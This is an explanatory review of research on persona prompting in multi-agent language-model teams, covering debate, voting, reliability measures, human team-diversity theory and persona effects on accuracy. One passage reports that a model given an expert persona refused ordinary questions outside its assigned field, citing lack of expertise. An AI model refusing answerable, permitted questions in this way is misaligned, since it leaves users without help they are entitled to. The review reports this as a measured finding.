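# Whether giving language model agents different personas makes a team of them more or less reliable

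## Personas, agent teams and how their reliability is measured

A language model agent is a program that runs a large language model on a task, often over many steps and with tools such as web search. Running another copy of the model takes only more computing time, so builders often run several as a team. Copies with the same instructions differ only by chance. A common way to make them differ more is to give each one a persona, which is an identity, character or point of view that the prompt (the model's written instructions) tells it to adopt.

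A team of three agents running on the same model might check a health article's claim that a daily aspirin prevents heart attacks in healthy people over seventy. The builder tells one agent that it is a sceptic who looks for the weak point in any claim, another that it is an advocate who makes the best case for the claim, and the third that it is a cardiologist with twenty years of practice. Each answers "supported" or "not supported" and gives reasons. They read one another's answers, may change their own, and then vote.

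The builder hopes the sceptic will raise an objection the others skip, or the cardiologist will bring up a trial the others leave out. But the three agents share all their training, so if the model learned something false about aspirin, a new description in the prompt may change the tone of the answers and leave the same mistake in all of them.

### Personas, roles and models

"Diverse agents" can mean several things, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

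Persona diversity means differences between the personas of agents that run on the same model. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, four mathematical personas: a professor who insists on formal proof, a physicist who thinks in pictures and analogies, a game designer who likes shortcuts, and a data scientist who treats every problem as a matter of probability. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) wrote a hundred personas, some much stranger, ranging from a meticulous analyst to a Zen master who speaks in koans.

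A role is a job within the team, with its own duties, such as writing, reviewing or deciding. Yang's four mathematicians had four personas but one role, since they all solved the same problem and voted on it. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey by Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction and defines a persona as characteristics "independent of a participant's functional role". In practice the two overlap. For example, "You are a security reviewer" names a job and suggests an outlook. The sceptic in the aspirin team has only a persona, because it does the same work as the other two agents. It would also have a role of its own if the builder took away its vote and had it only list objections.

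Model diversity means that a team's agents run on different underlying models, which can differ in what they know. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that personas on one base model do not supply the different knowledge that comes from different training. However, the models in a mixed team usually also differ in strength, so the team may do well only because it contains one good model.

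The practice dates from 2023. Du and colleagues had several instances of a GPT model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise, and they reported gains in arithmetic and factual accuracy without using any personas. Liang and colleagues set an "angel" debater against a "devil", with a judge to decide, and Chan and colleagues gave the debaters in their ChatEval system different characters. MetaGPT, from the same year, divided software work among agents acting as architect, coder and tester. Companies now offer similar arrangements. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature of its coding tool, suggests a team with one member on user experience, one on technical architecture and one "playing devil's advocate". By default, they all run on the lead session's model. xAI's *Multi Agent* describes a version of Grok in which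 4 or 16 specialised agents discuss a query and a leader writes the answer.

Motger and colleagues found distinct personas in 53.6% of the 151 debate designs they reviewed. The designs came from 141 research papers from 2023 to 2025, so the figure doesn't directly measure how common personas are in commercial systems. They define personas broadly enough to include a pair of opposing stances, such as prosecution and defence, but exclude teams whose members do separate subtasks and only pass results along. The figure is hard to reconcile with their report that 53.6% of designs specify no persona beyond the generic task prompt, which would leave only 46.4% with any explicit persona. Together, the two figures support only a rough estimate of about half. Fewer designs, 27.8%, mix base models.

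### Debate and voting

Most controlled experiments on persona teams use multi-agent debate, a procedure that Yang and colleagues write down compactly. Let *q* be the question, *I* one agent's own instructions, and *O* all the agents' answers from the round before. The model *p* then produces:

- in round one, answer = *p*(*q*, *I*)
- in every later round, answer = *p*(*q*, *O*, *I*)

A persona is part of *I*. Persona diversity varies *I* from agent to agent and keeps *p* fixed, while model diversity varies *p*.

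In the first round, each agent answers without seeing the others' answers. The program that runs the team then copies all the answers, usually with their reasoning, into every agent's next prompt. In Yang's mathematics experiments, that prompt includes an instruction to listen carefully to the other solutions and update one's own if necessary. Each agent keeps or changes its answer, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until all agents agree. Finally, the program takes the most common answer, or a judge picks one.

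No step in this procedure checks which agent is right. In the aspirin team, the advocate may change its answer because the cardiologist cites a decisive trial, but the sceptic may also abandon a correct answer because two other agents confidently disagree.

A persona team's results depend on the rule it uses to reach a decision. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) generated three expert personas for each task and varied only the decision rule. Under their consensus rules, discussion stops once more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agree. Under their voting rules, agents discuss for three turns and then choose among the proposed solutions. With Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, voting averaged 54.8% on a set of long murder mysteries and consensus 28.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, consensus did better, with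 36.0% against 31.1% for voting. One voting rule let agents approve as many solutions as they liked. They tended to approve everything, so it failed to produce a decision 59% of the time.

The main alternative to debate is sampling with voting, also called self-consistency, which involves no conversation. A program sends the same prompt to the same model several times and takes the most common answer. The answers vary because the model generates words partly at random.

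### What to compare a persona team with

Suppose a persona team answers 75% of a set of questions correctly and a single agent answers 70%. If cost doesn't matter, a builder choosing between only those two systems would pick the team. But the five-point difference could come from the personas, the discussion, or simply having more answers to count.

The single agent has to run on the same model as the team, or differences between the models will affect the comparison. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested how well debating panels judge whether evidence supports a text. When the researchers changed the single reference model but kept the dataset and prompt format fixed, several of the differences between the panels and the single model changed sign. On one dataset, a large positive difference became a small negative one.

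To isolate the effect of the personas, the experimenter runs the team without them, keeping the model, number of agents, number of rounds and decision rule the same. If the plain team scores 76%, the personas in this example lowered the team's score by one percentage point, regardless of how the persona team compared with a single agent.

A fair test of discussion compares debate with voting on a matched budget, meaning that both methods may generate the same number of answers. This matters because a vote over more answers tends to be right more often even without discussion. In an idealised case, where independent answers to yes-or-no questions are each right 60% of the time, a vote of three is right about 65% of the time and a vote of nine about 73%. Three agents who debate for three rounds generate nine answers, so the fair comparison is a vote over nine samples. Yang and colleagues set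 the limit at sixteen answers and compared sixteen samples with debates of 2 agents over 8 rounds, 4 over 4, and 8 over 2. Ferreira and colleagues ran the whole set of comparisons on 23 open-weight models and found that plain debate had an advantage over a single agent but not over nine samples.

Methods that produce the same number of answers can use very different numbers of tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. In Ferreira's experiments, the two methods generated almost the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens because every agent rereads its peers' answers in every round. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured token use on medical questions in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. A vote over five answers used 4.96 times the tokens of a single answer, and a committee whose members reviewed one another used 10.73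 times as many. Researchers usually match budgets by number of answers, which lets debate use more tokens.

### Measures of reliability

The table gives invented results for the aspirin team on ten health claims. It shows whether each agent's first answer was right, what a vote on those answers would have given, and what the team answered after discussion.

| Claim | Sceptic | Advocate | Cardiologist | First vote | After discussion |
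|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
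| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Final accuracy, the share of questions the team gets right after the discussion, is 60%. It was also 60% before the discussion, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the discussion corrected the team's answer on claim 7 and made its answer on claim 6 wrong. A change from a wrong answer to the right one is a corrective flip, and a change from the right answer to a wrong one is a harmful flip. The change in accuracy is the number of corrective flips minus the number of harmful flips, divided by the number of questions.

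In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), three copies of the model GLM-4.6, without personas, debated 200 MMLU-Pro questions. Before discussion, the majority was right on 152. Debate made 6 of those answers wrong and corrected 5 of the other 48, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. Debate corrected about 10% of the wrong answers and made only about 4% of the right ones wrong, but accuracy still fell because there were about three times as many right answers to begin with.

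Counting only the harmful flips is just as misleading. Across 6,925 debates with models from seven families, Li and colleagues calculated that stopping every team at its first vote would have prevented 251 harmful flips but also 804 corrective ones. Other studies found more harmful flips than corrective ones. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), standard debate on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, turned 14.85% of answers from right to wrong and 6.11% from wrong to right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports the same pattern, but for individual agents' answers, whereas Li and colleagues track the majority's answer. The two counts can differ for the same debate, since one agent may change its answer without changing the majority's.

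Another measure compares the team with its best member. The cardiologist alone was right on eight claims and the team on six. Pappu and colleagues divide the shortfall by the best member's score and call the result the relative synergy gap, which here is (8 − 6) / 8, or 25%. They take two terms from research on human groups. A team shows strong synergy if it matches or beats its best member, and weak synergy if it beats its members' average. This team shows neither, because its members also average six. The measure needs some care with persona teams, because someone has to know which member is best before using that member alone, and among copies of one model the "best" may just be the luckiest over a short test.

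The last measure is the share of questions on which at least one agent was right at first but the team's final answer was wrong. In the table, this happened on claims 6, 8 and 9, or 30% of the claims. Claim 10 does not count because no agent was right at first. Personas might help on claim 10 by widening the range of answers, but on claims 8 and 9 the right answer was already among the agents' first answers and the team failed to pick it.

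Real teams lose a good deal of accuracy this way. Ji and colleagues found that their medical teams would have been 13 to 14 percentage points more accurate if they had kept every right answer that some agent gave at the start. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the worst case was a team of Ministral-3-8B agents on hard arithmetic problems. At least one agent produced the right answer in 53.0% of cases, but the team's final answer was right in 20.7%. Such gaps overstate what a better procedure could recover, at least on multiple-choice tests. Three agents who guess at random among four options will include the right one 58% of the time, but they could not work out by discussion which guess was right.

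All of these measures also depend on routine scoring decisions. Debaters quote one another, so a program that takes the first answer in a reply may credit an agent with another agent's answer. Ferreira and colleagues take the last answer instead. Li and colleagues break ties alphabetically, and in a subset they checked, this rule applied to about a tenth of the majority counts. Ferreira's team also found that long debate transcripts had exceeded the amount of text some models could take in, with no error message. Correcting this fault alone moved debate from 1.8 points behind sampling with voting to level with it, which is reason to be wary of any persona effect of a point or two.

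## Why diversity both helps and hurts human teams

Research on diverse human teams goes back to the early 1960s, and for much of that time two theories gave opposite predictions. According to one, differences between members give a team more knowledge and ideas to draw on. According to the other, social identity theory, people tend to favour those they see as their own kind, so a mixed team will cooperate less and quarrel more. In 2004 the psychologists Daan van Knippenberg, Carsten De Dreu and Astrid Homan combined the two in the categorization-elaboration model, which explains how the same difference between members can help or damage a team.

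### The categorization-elaboration model

Suppose three people, rather than three agents, check the health article's claim about aspirin. A cardiologist knows of a large trial. A nurse has seen older patients on aspirin suffer serious bleeding. A statistician notices that the article gives a percentage reduction in risk without giving the risk itself. None of them has all three pieces of information.

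According to the theory, these differences benefit the group only if it engages in information elaboration, which has four steps. Members tell one another what they know and think, each works through what the others have said, each reports back what they made of it, and the group discusses and combines the results. If the nurse mentions bleeding and the others nod and move on, the group has completed only the first step. Disagreement may prompt elaboration, but the theory attributes the benefit to the elaboration itself.

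Several conditions affect how much a group gains from diversity. The task has to require processing information and making decisions, so a mixture of professions should do little for a team packing boxes. The members must want to get the answer right, or they will settle for the first acceptable one. They also need enough ability to use what they hear, because the statistician's point doesn't help colleagues who can't follow it.

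The other half of the theory concerns social categorisation, the sorting of people into "us" and "them". People are more likely to sort themselves by a difference if it splits the group cleanly, if the split makes sense to them, and if the difference comes easily to mind. Suppose a panel has two doctors, both older men, and two nurses, both younger women. Profession, age and sex all divide the panel into the same two groups, an alignment researchers call a faultline.

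Noticing the division harms the group only when members also feel a threat to the standing or distinctness of their own side, for instance when the doctors hear the nurses' remark about bleeding as a challenge to their authority. They then like and trust the other side less and stop taking in what it has to offer, so the group loses the use of the knowledge it was put together for.

Many researchers before 2004 sorted the differences between team members into good and bad ones. They expected job-related differences, such as training, to bring knowledge, and demographic ones, such as age or ethnicity, to bring friction. Van Knippenberg and his co-authors rejected this division because differences in training can also cause rivalry between professions, and people of different ages can have different relevant experience.

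A theory that allows for both gains and losses is hard to refute with performance figures alone, since almost any result will fit. Its claims about the steps between diversity and performance are easier to refute: that gains come through elaboration, and that losses come when a threat to group identity disrupts it. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, a systematic review of the research since the theory appeared, found that studies often measure these steps in ways that don't match the theory's propositions, and that most treat them as static. The theory as a whole is cited much more widely than it is tested, but one link has some support. In a meta-analysis of 406 effects from 38,304 teams, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues found more social categorisation in demographically diverse teams.

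### Separation, variety and disparity

"Diversity" also covers several kinds of difference. In 2007 the management researchers David Harrison and Katherine Klein distinguished separation, variety and disparity. The agent examples below apply their terms to prompted language models.

| Kind | What differs | Greatest when | Among people | Among prompted agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Position on a scale of opinion or values | Half the team sits at each extreme | Half a health panel favours preventive drugs and half distrusts them | Prompts tell half the agents to defend a claim and half to attack it |
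| Variety | Kind of knowledge or experience | Every member has a different kind | A cardiologist, a nurse and a statistician | Each agent receives different documents |
| Disparity | Share of status, power or resources | One member has nearly all of it | Junior doctors don't contradict the head of department | The prompts present one agent to the others as the leading expert |

Harrison and Klein expected separation to produce distrust and conflict, variety to improve decisions, and disparity to keep low-ranking members quiet. They also argued that each kind needs its own measure. The standard deviation suits separation, and researchers often use Blau's index for variety. The index is 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is the share of members in each category.

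Which of two teams is more diverse can depend on the measure used. Suppose the members of one four-person panel hold opinions of 1, 1, 7 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and the members of another hold opinions of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The first panel has the higher standard deviation (3.0 against about 2.2), but the second has the higher Blau index (0.75 against 0.50) if each distinct opinion counts as a category.

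Persona teams make the problem worse. A sceptic, an advocate and a cardiologist score 0.67 on Blau's index, the highest possible value for three members, even if all three are copies of one language model, because the index counts only labels. The label "cardiologist" is good evidence that a person has years of training the others lack, but in a prompt it is only an instruction. If the other agents defer to the cardiologist anyway, the builder has added disparity when they meant to add variety. The sceptic and the advocate differ mainly in their starting positions, which is separation, the kind of diversity Harrison and Klein expected to do harm.

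### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses of team diversity, which pool the results of many studies, mostly report a correlation, *r*, between how diverse teams are on some attribute and how well they perform. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in performance that is associated with diversity, so a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 1% of the variation.

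Sujin and Irwin Horwitz pooled 35 studies of team diversity in 2007. In 2009, Joshi and Roh's *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* covered 8,757 teams in real organisations, excluding top management. Hans van Dijk and colleagues published a larger analysis in 2012. The largest is *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (2024), by Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, who searched for studies in 13 languages. It is a registered report, so the researchers fixed their plan and had it reviewed before they knew the results.

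| Meta-analysis | Studies | Effect sizes | Demographic | Job-related | Cognitive or "deep-level" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and Horwitz | 35 | 78 | not significant | 0.10 | – |
| Joshi and Roh | 39 | 117 | −0.03 | 0.04 | – |
| van Dijk and colleagues | 146 | 612 | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.05 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Wallrich and colleagues | 615 | 2,638 | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

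The columns aren't perfectly comparable. Joshi and Roh count education as job-related, for example, while Wallrich and colleagues count it as cognitive. But all the averages are tiny. Across every kind of diversity, Wallrich and colleagues found a correlation of 0.024 between diversity and performance. If both followed a bell curve, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 50.8% of the time.

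The spread around that average is much larger than the average itself. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.167 and 0.215. By the same conversion, the more diverse team would win about 45% of the time at the low end of that range and 57% at the high end. So diversity helps in some settings and hurts in others, which the average obscures. We would expect roughly this pattern if gains from knowledge and losses from division often cancel out, though other explanations would fit it too.

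The largest analysis gives little support to the older idea that some kinds of diversity help teams and others hurt them. The distinction between demographic, cognitive and job-related diversity explains only 0.2% of the variation in its results. Some of the contrast in earlier work may also have come from the people who rated the teams. Van Dijk and colleagues found significant links between diversity and performance only in subjective ratings, not in objective measures such as financial results. When Wallrich and colleagues restricted their data to objective measures, the three kinds of diversity had nearly identical correlations with performance. Supervisors who expect a cross-functional team to do well may rate it higher. An evaluator of agent teams who can see that an answer came from "a doctor, a lawyer and a sceptic" might do the same.

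Differences that bring distinct knowledge to a team correlate somewhat more strongly with its performance than other differences do. The highest correlation in Joshi and Roh's analysis was 0.13, for functional background, such as having engineers and marketing staff on one team. Wallrich and colleagues found small positive correlations for differences in function, degree subject and nationality, and no significant ones for age, ethnicity, level of education or personal values. They suggest that people who differ in function, degree subject or nationality tend to know different things. They acknowledge that gender and length of service don't quite fit this explanation, because they also had positive correlations.

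The word "cognitive" is misleading when applied to personas, because 60% of the cognitive data in this meta-analysis concerns level of education or degree subject, not ways of thinking. A cautious analyst and a bold one differ in temperament, for which the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. Wallrich and colleagues call their result for personality inconclusive. They also summarise earlier meta-analyses, including one by Triana and colleagues (2021) that pooled 94 studies of differences in personality, values and culture. It found that these differences had no link with performance (−0.01) but were associated with more conflict (0.14) and poorer teamwork (−0.13). Another, by Peeters and colleagues (2006), found that teams whose members differed in conscientiousness did worse (−0.24), though that figure rests on few studies and may reflect the harm done by one careless member. Even so,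 this literature contains no evidence that a mixture of temperaments is valuable in itself.

The kind of work makes a small difference, in the direction the theory predicts. The average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. It was 0.056 when the outcome was creativity or innovation and 0.020 for other outcomes. Correlations for job-related and cognitive diversity were also more positive when tasks were more complex.

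Joshi and Roh found larger contrasts when they compared teams in different settings. Mixed-gender teams did worse in occupations dominated by men (−0.09) and better in balanced ones (0.11), and the pattern for ethnicity was similar. This fits the categorisation half of the theory, since a lone woman in a male-dominated occupation is easier to see as an outsider. But the two gender figures rest on only 12 and 7 effect sizes. With far more data, Wallrich and colleagues found that none of their preregistered explanations accounted for even 5% of the variation in results. They couldn't test some of the most relevant explanations, such as whether members felt safe speaking up, because the original studies rarely reported them.

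Almost all of this evidence is correlational, and 43% of the largest dataset concerns top management teams. A successful company can recruit more widely, so diversity may result from performance as well as affect it.

### Changing what a group believes about its differences

An experiment can test more directly why diversity helps or hurts. In *Bridging Faultlines by Valuing Diversity*, Homan, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2006) formed decision-making groups of two men and two women. They deepened the division between the men and women by seating them as separate pairs and giving them invented personality results that matched the split. They then persuaded some groups that diversity helps a team perform, and others that similarity does.

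The researchers also varied who knew what. In half the conditions, all four members received the same twelve items of information. In the others, everyone received four common items, the men received four more, and the women received a different four. Every group had the same twelve items in total, so the amount of information couldn't explain any effect of dividing it. Raters who did not know which groups had received divided information scored how thoroughly each group discussed and integrated the items.

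When the information was divided among members, groups that believed in diversity performed better than groups that believed in similarity. They also elaborated more, which statistically accounted for the difference in performance. When every member had all twelve items, the belief made no difference to performance.

This is good evidence that beliefs can change how a divided group uses its knowledge, because the researchers assigned the beliefs. The evidence that elaboration was the cause is weaker, since they only measured it. Groups that were doing well for some other reason might also have talked more thoroughly.

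The experiment is unusually similar to a persona team. A builder could put a short message about the value of differences in a prompt. Copies of one language model that read the same question also resemble the groups in which everyone had all twelve items, and the message did not help those groups.

### How far the human analogy carries

The human cardiologist in the example remembers a trial because she read about it, and the nurse remembers patients he treated. Each would still know these things if someone introduced them by the wrong job title. Copies of one language model share the same training, so changing an agent's persona from "cardiologist" to "nurse" doesn't give it memories of treating patients.

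*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) calls agent teams a "partial organizational analogue". Like human organisations, they divide work, pass along partial results and produce joint outcomes. But motivation, identity, trust and accountability hold human organisations together, while agent teams depend on prompts, memory, tools and permissions. A reviewer agent reviews because it is instructed to, not because it has absorbed the standards of a profession. Liu calls it "pseudo-diversity" when agents look independent but make the same errors, and expects free-form debate to scale poorly unless the agents draw on different models, tools or evidence.

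Some of Liu's evidence comes from simulations that vary how closely the agents' errors are related. These can show how much shared errors would hurt a team, but they don't measure how closely the errors of real persona agents are related, which is the point in dispute.

Personas could still help, because a language model doesn't put everything it has learned into each answer. If its training included the aspirin trial, a cardiologist persona might bring it up where a plain prompt didn't, much as a colleague's question can remind someone of a fact they already knew. Personas could then increase the variety of what the agents say without adding to what the underlying model has learned. That variety would matter to the discussion, because the other agents can only respond to what appears in the text. But no persona can bring up a trial that was missing from the training data, and a persona that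 encourages the agent to sound like an expert may lead it to invent a trial. Repeated sampling from a plain prompt also brings up different facts by chance, so a persona has to do better than that to be useful.

The analogy is also uncertain for the harms of diversity. As far as anyone has established, agents have no career or standing to protect, so a persona team might avoid the resentment that blocks elaboration among people. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of people defending their side. An agent prompted to be an advocate may hold on to a bad argument because advocates in its training text do, and the team would lose the benefit of discussion as it would if the agent felt threatened. Agents may instead give way too easily because they have nothing to defend.

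### What the theory predicts for persona teams

If the theory about human teams also applies to language models, the information available to the agents should matter more than their persona descriptions. Three personas reading the same question should do little better than three plain copies, while agents with different documents or different underlying models should gain more. But personas might also help agents recall knowledge that a plain prompt leaves unused. Researchers can test this before the agents discuss anything, by checking whether the right answer appears more often among a persona team's first answers than among the same number of plain samples.

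Gains should also come through discussion. Corrective flips should tend to follow exchanges in which one agent takes up a fact or objection from another and works out what it implies. Personas might instead help only because differently worded prompts lead to different mistakes, which a vote can cancel out. The advantage would then already appear in the first vote, and discussion would add nothing to it. Personas would still be useful to a builder in that case, though not because of elaboration.

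Diversity should help more with complex or creative work than with questions that need a single remembered fact. The benefit should also depend on ability, because a small language model that can't follow a long argument won't make use of a good objection. Diversity might therefore help stronger models even if it fails to help small ones. But stronger models might also benefit less, since an agent that already considers the main objections leaves less for its teammates to add.

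Personas that assign fixed stances should make agents slower to accept good reasons, and personas that signal rank should make the others defer to a high-ranking agent whether or not it is right. A simple test is to keep an agent's answer and reasoning the same and change only the title the others see. If the agent persuades more of them as a "cardiologist" than as a "student", the title is adding status and no information, and the others should switch from right answers to wrong ones more often when the cardiologist is wrong.

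## What a persona changes in a single agent

A persona's effect on each agent carries over to the team. The word "cardiologist" might make one agent in the aspirin team more accurate, which gives the team a better member to start with, or less accurate, in which case discussion has to make up the loss before the team gains anything.

### Expert personas on hard factual questions

In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton business school tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level biology, physics and chemistry, and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Some prompts described the model as a world-class expert in a field. Others described it as a layperson, a young child who sometimes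 mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

On GPQA, no expert persona significantly improved any model. The only significant gain, 9.8 percentage points, came from the young-child persona on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers attributed it to a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas did not significantly improve five of the six models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better with all five expert personas (by 8.9 points with the engineer, for example).

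Matching the expert persona to the question didn't help either, as models given a physics persona did no better on physics questions than with the plain prompt. A mismatch could do harm. When a question was outside its assigned field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer an average of 10.56 times out of 25, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. In a team of specialists from different fields, most agents are outside their own field on most questions.

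Personas that implied ignorance lowered scores more consistently. A toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models, according to Wharton's own magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. So a one-line description can keep a model from answering questions it could otherwise get right, though one that implies expertise rarely improves its accuracy.

### The dispute over the Wharton result

Mullens and Shen object in *The Arrival of AGI?* (2026) that the Wharton study found no benefit because of how it was designed. Some features of the design support a version of this objection. For example, the system prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the study compared expert personas with a mild compliment rather than with no description. Generic lines like this can affect accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) removed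 the default system prompt from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and its MMLU score fell from 68.4% to 64.0%. When they did the same with Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell by only 0.4 points.

The experiment could also have missed modest effects. Asking each question 25 times gives a precise score for that question but doesn't increase the number of questions. The interval around the young-child gain ran from 2.9 to 16.4 points. With margins that wide, a persona that truly added three points would usually look like one that added nothing. Because the questions were multiple-choice, a more thorough explanation earned no credit. The result therefore covers only factual accuracy, the scope stated in the full title of *Playing Pretend*.

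But the design could produce a positive result, and it did on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers had also picked MMLU-Pro subjects with lower scores to leave room for improvement. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used a cleaner baseline, comparing expert personas with no persona, and found only slightly more favorable results. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when the prompt named a fairly specific expertise, and got significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, given very narrow expert personas, got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

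The objection therefore weakens the claim that expert personas do nothing for accuracy. It doesn't rescue the claim that they reliably improve it.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Hu and colleagues argue that whether a persona helps depends on the stage of training in which the model learned the skill a task needs. A model learns most of its facts in the first stage, when it is trained to predict text. It learns tone, format and when to refuse in a later stage, from examples and ratings of good answers. Because a persona is an instruction about how to behave, they expect it to strengthen what the model learned in the later stage and interfere with recalling facts.

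The study tested small models on MMLU, on MT-Bench (open-ended requests that another model scores from 1 to 10), and on three sets of harmful requests that models should refuse. The table compares each model's default prompt with an expert persona matched to the task.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MT-Bench score | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
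| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9% → 62.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Accuracy fell in all five models, and refusals rose in the three that already refused sometimes. The evidence on open-ended writing is weaker. Hu and colleagues report MT-Bench gains of 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions, and a loss of 0.65 for coding. But the margins of error on single categories are often around half a point, and the overall score rose clearly in only two models.

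Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the largest drops in accuracy. With the expert persona, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.8% on the social science part of MMLU, where random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options. A model that had only become worse at recalling facts should not score below chance, so the persona may have disrupted the way the model gave its answers.

Longer persona descriptions lowered accuracy and raised refusals more than short ones. A minimal persona lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. A long "safety monitor" persona raised refusals on one set of harmful requests by 17.7 points, about twice as much as a minimal one. Details irrelevant to the task can also reduce accuracy. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name or a favourite colour, accuracy dropped by almost 30 points in the worst cases.

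Personas seem especially harmful to the accuracy of small models. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), telling Phi-3 Mini to answer as a practising physician cut its accuracy on medical exam questions from 48.0% to 26.5%. This was also the worst prompt style for the other small models tested.

Differences in training may explain part of the spread. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) divide a model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best, so a score of 1 means the persona makes no difference. Among released models, the Qwen3 family scored higher than Llama 3 and Gemma 3 on mathematics. Oh and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a right answer regardless of its style. Their controlled experiment supports this only weakly. When applied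 to one base model, such training raised the score on a set of harder problems from 0.619 to 0.675, while ordinary training on worked examples raised it to 0.805 but made the model less accurate. Mixing many personas into the reinforcement learning raised the score to 0.818 with no loss of accuracy.

Developers now use a lot of this kind of training, which would fit the remark by Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, that personas matter "less today". It would also mean that giving personas to newer models is safer, but that it is harder to make those models differ from one another.

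### Reasoning or only manner

A persona could leave accuracy unchanged and still alter what an agent contributes to a discussion. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. With the best method of choosing a role, the rating for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy barely changed (4.05 against 4.01). The role slightly improved answers to requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain, but made explanations of concepts worse.

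Answers may score higher on ratings like these because they sound expert. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives newer and better evidence that the content changes as well. The researchers took requests in which real users had assigned a role to a chatbot and ran each one with and without the role. On a 100-point scale, the role raised ratings of expert depth by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen3.5 models, by 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and by 7.7 for GPT-5.4. It made almost no difference to the ratings for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3 70B. The average gain remained after the researchers controlled for answer length, and judges from other model families confirmed it on a subset.

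One of their examples is a request for Python code to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a persona, the model described a generic prediction program. When the prompt added "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that large amounts of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because they may cause swelling. The model must have already had this medical knowledge, so the example shows a persona bringing out something useful that the plain prompt did not, even though a data scientist isn't the obvious person to supply it. The researchers chose the example to illustrate their point, so it doesn't tell us how often this happens.

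With a persona, however, every model became worse at obeying explicit rules, such as a word limit or a ban on certain words. The share of answers that met all the rules fell by between 17 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 30 (Llama 3.3 70B). A program checked these rules, so a judge's taste can't explain the drop. Compliance fell more for rules about the body of the text than for rules about its outer format. These failures matter in a team because one agent's output is often another's input.

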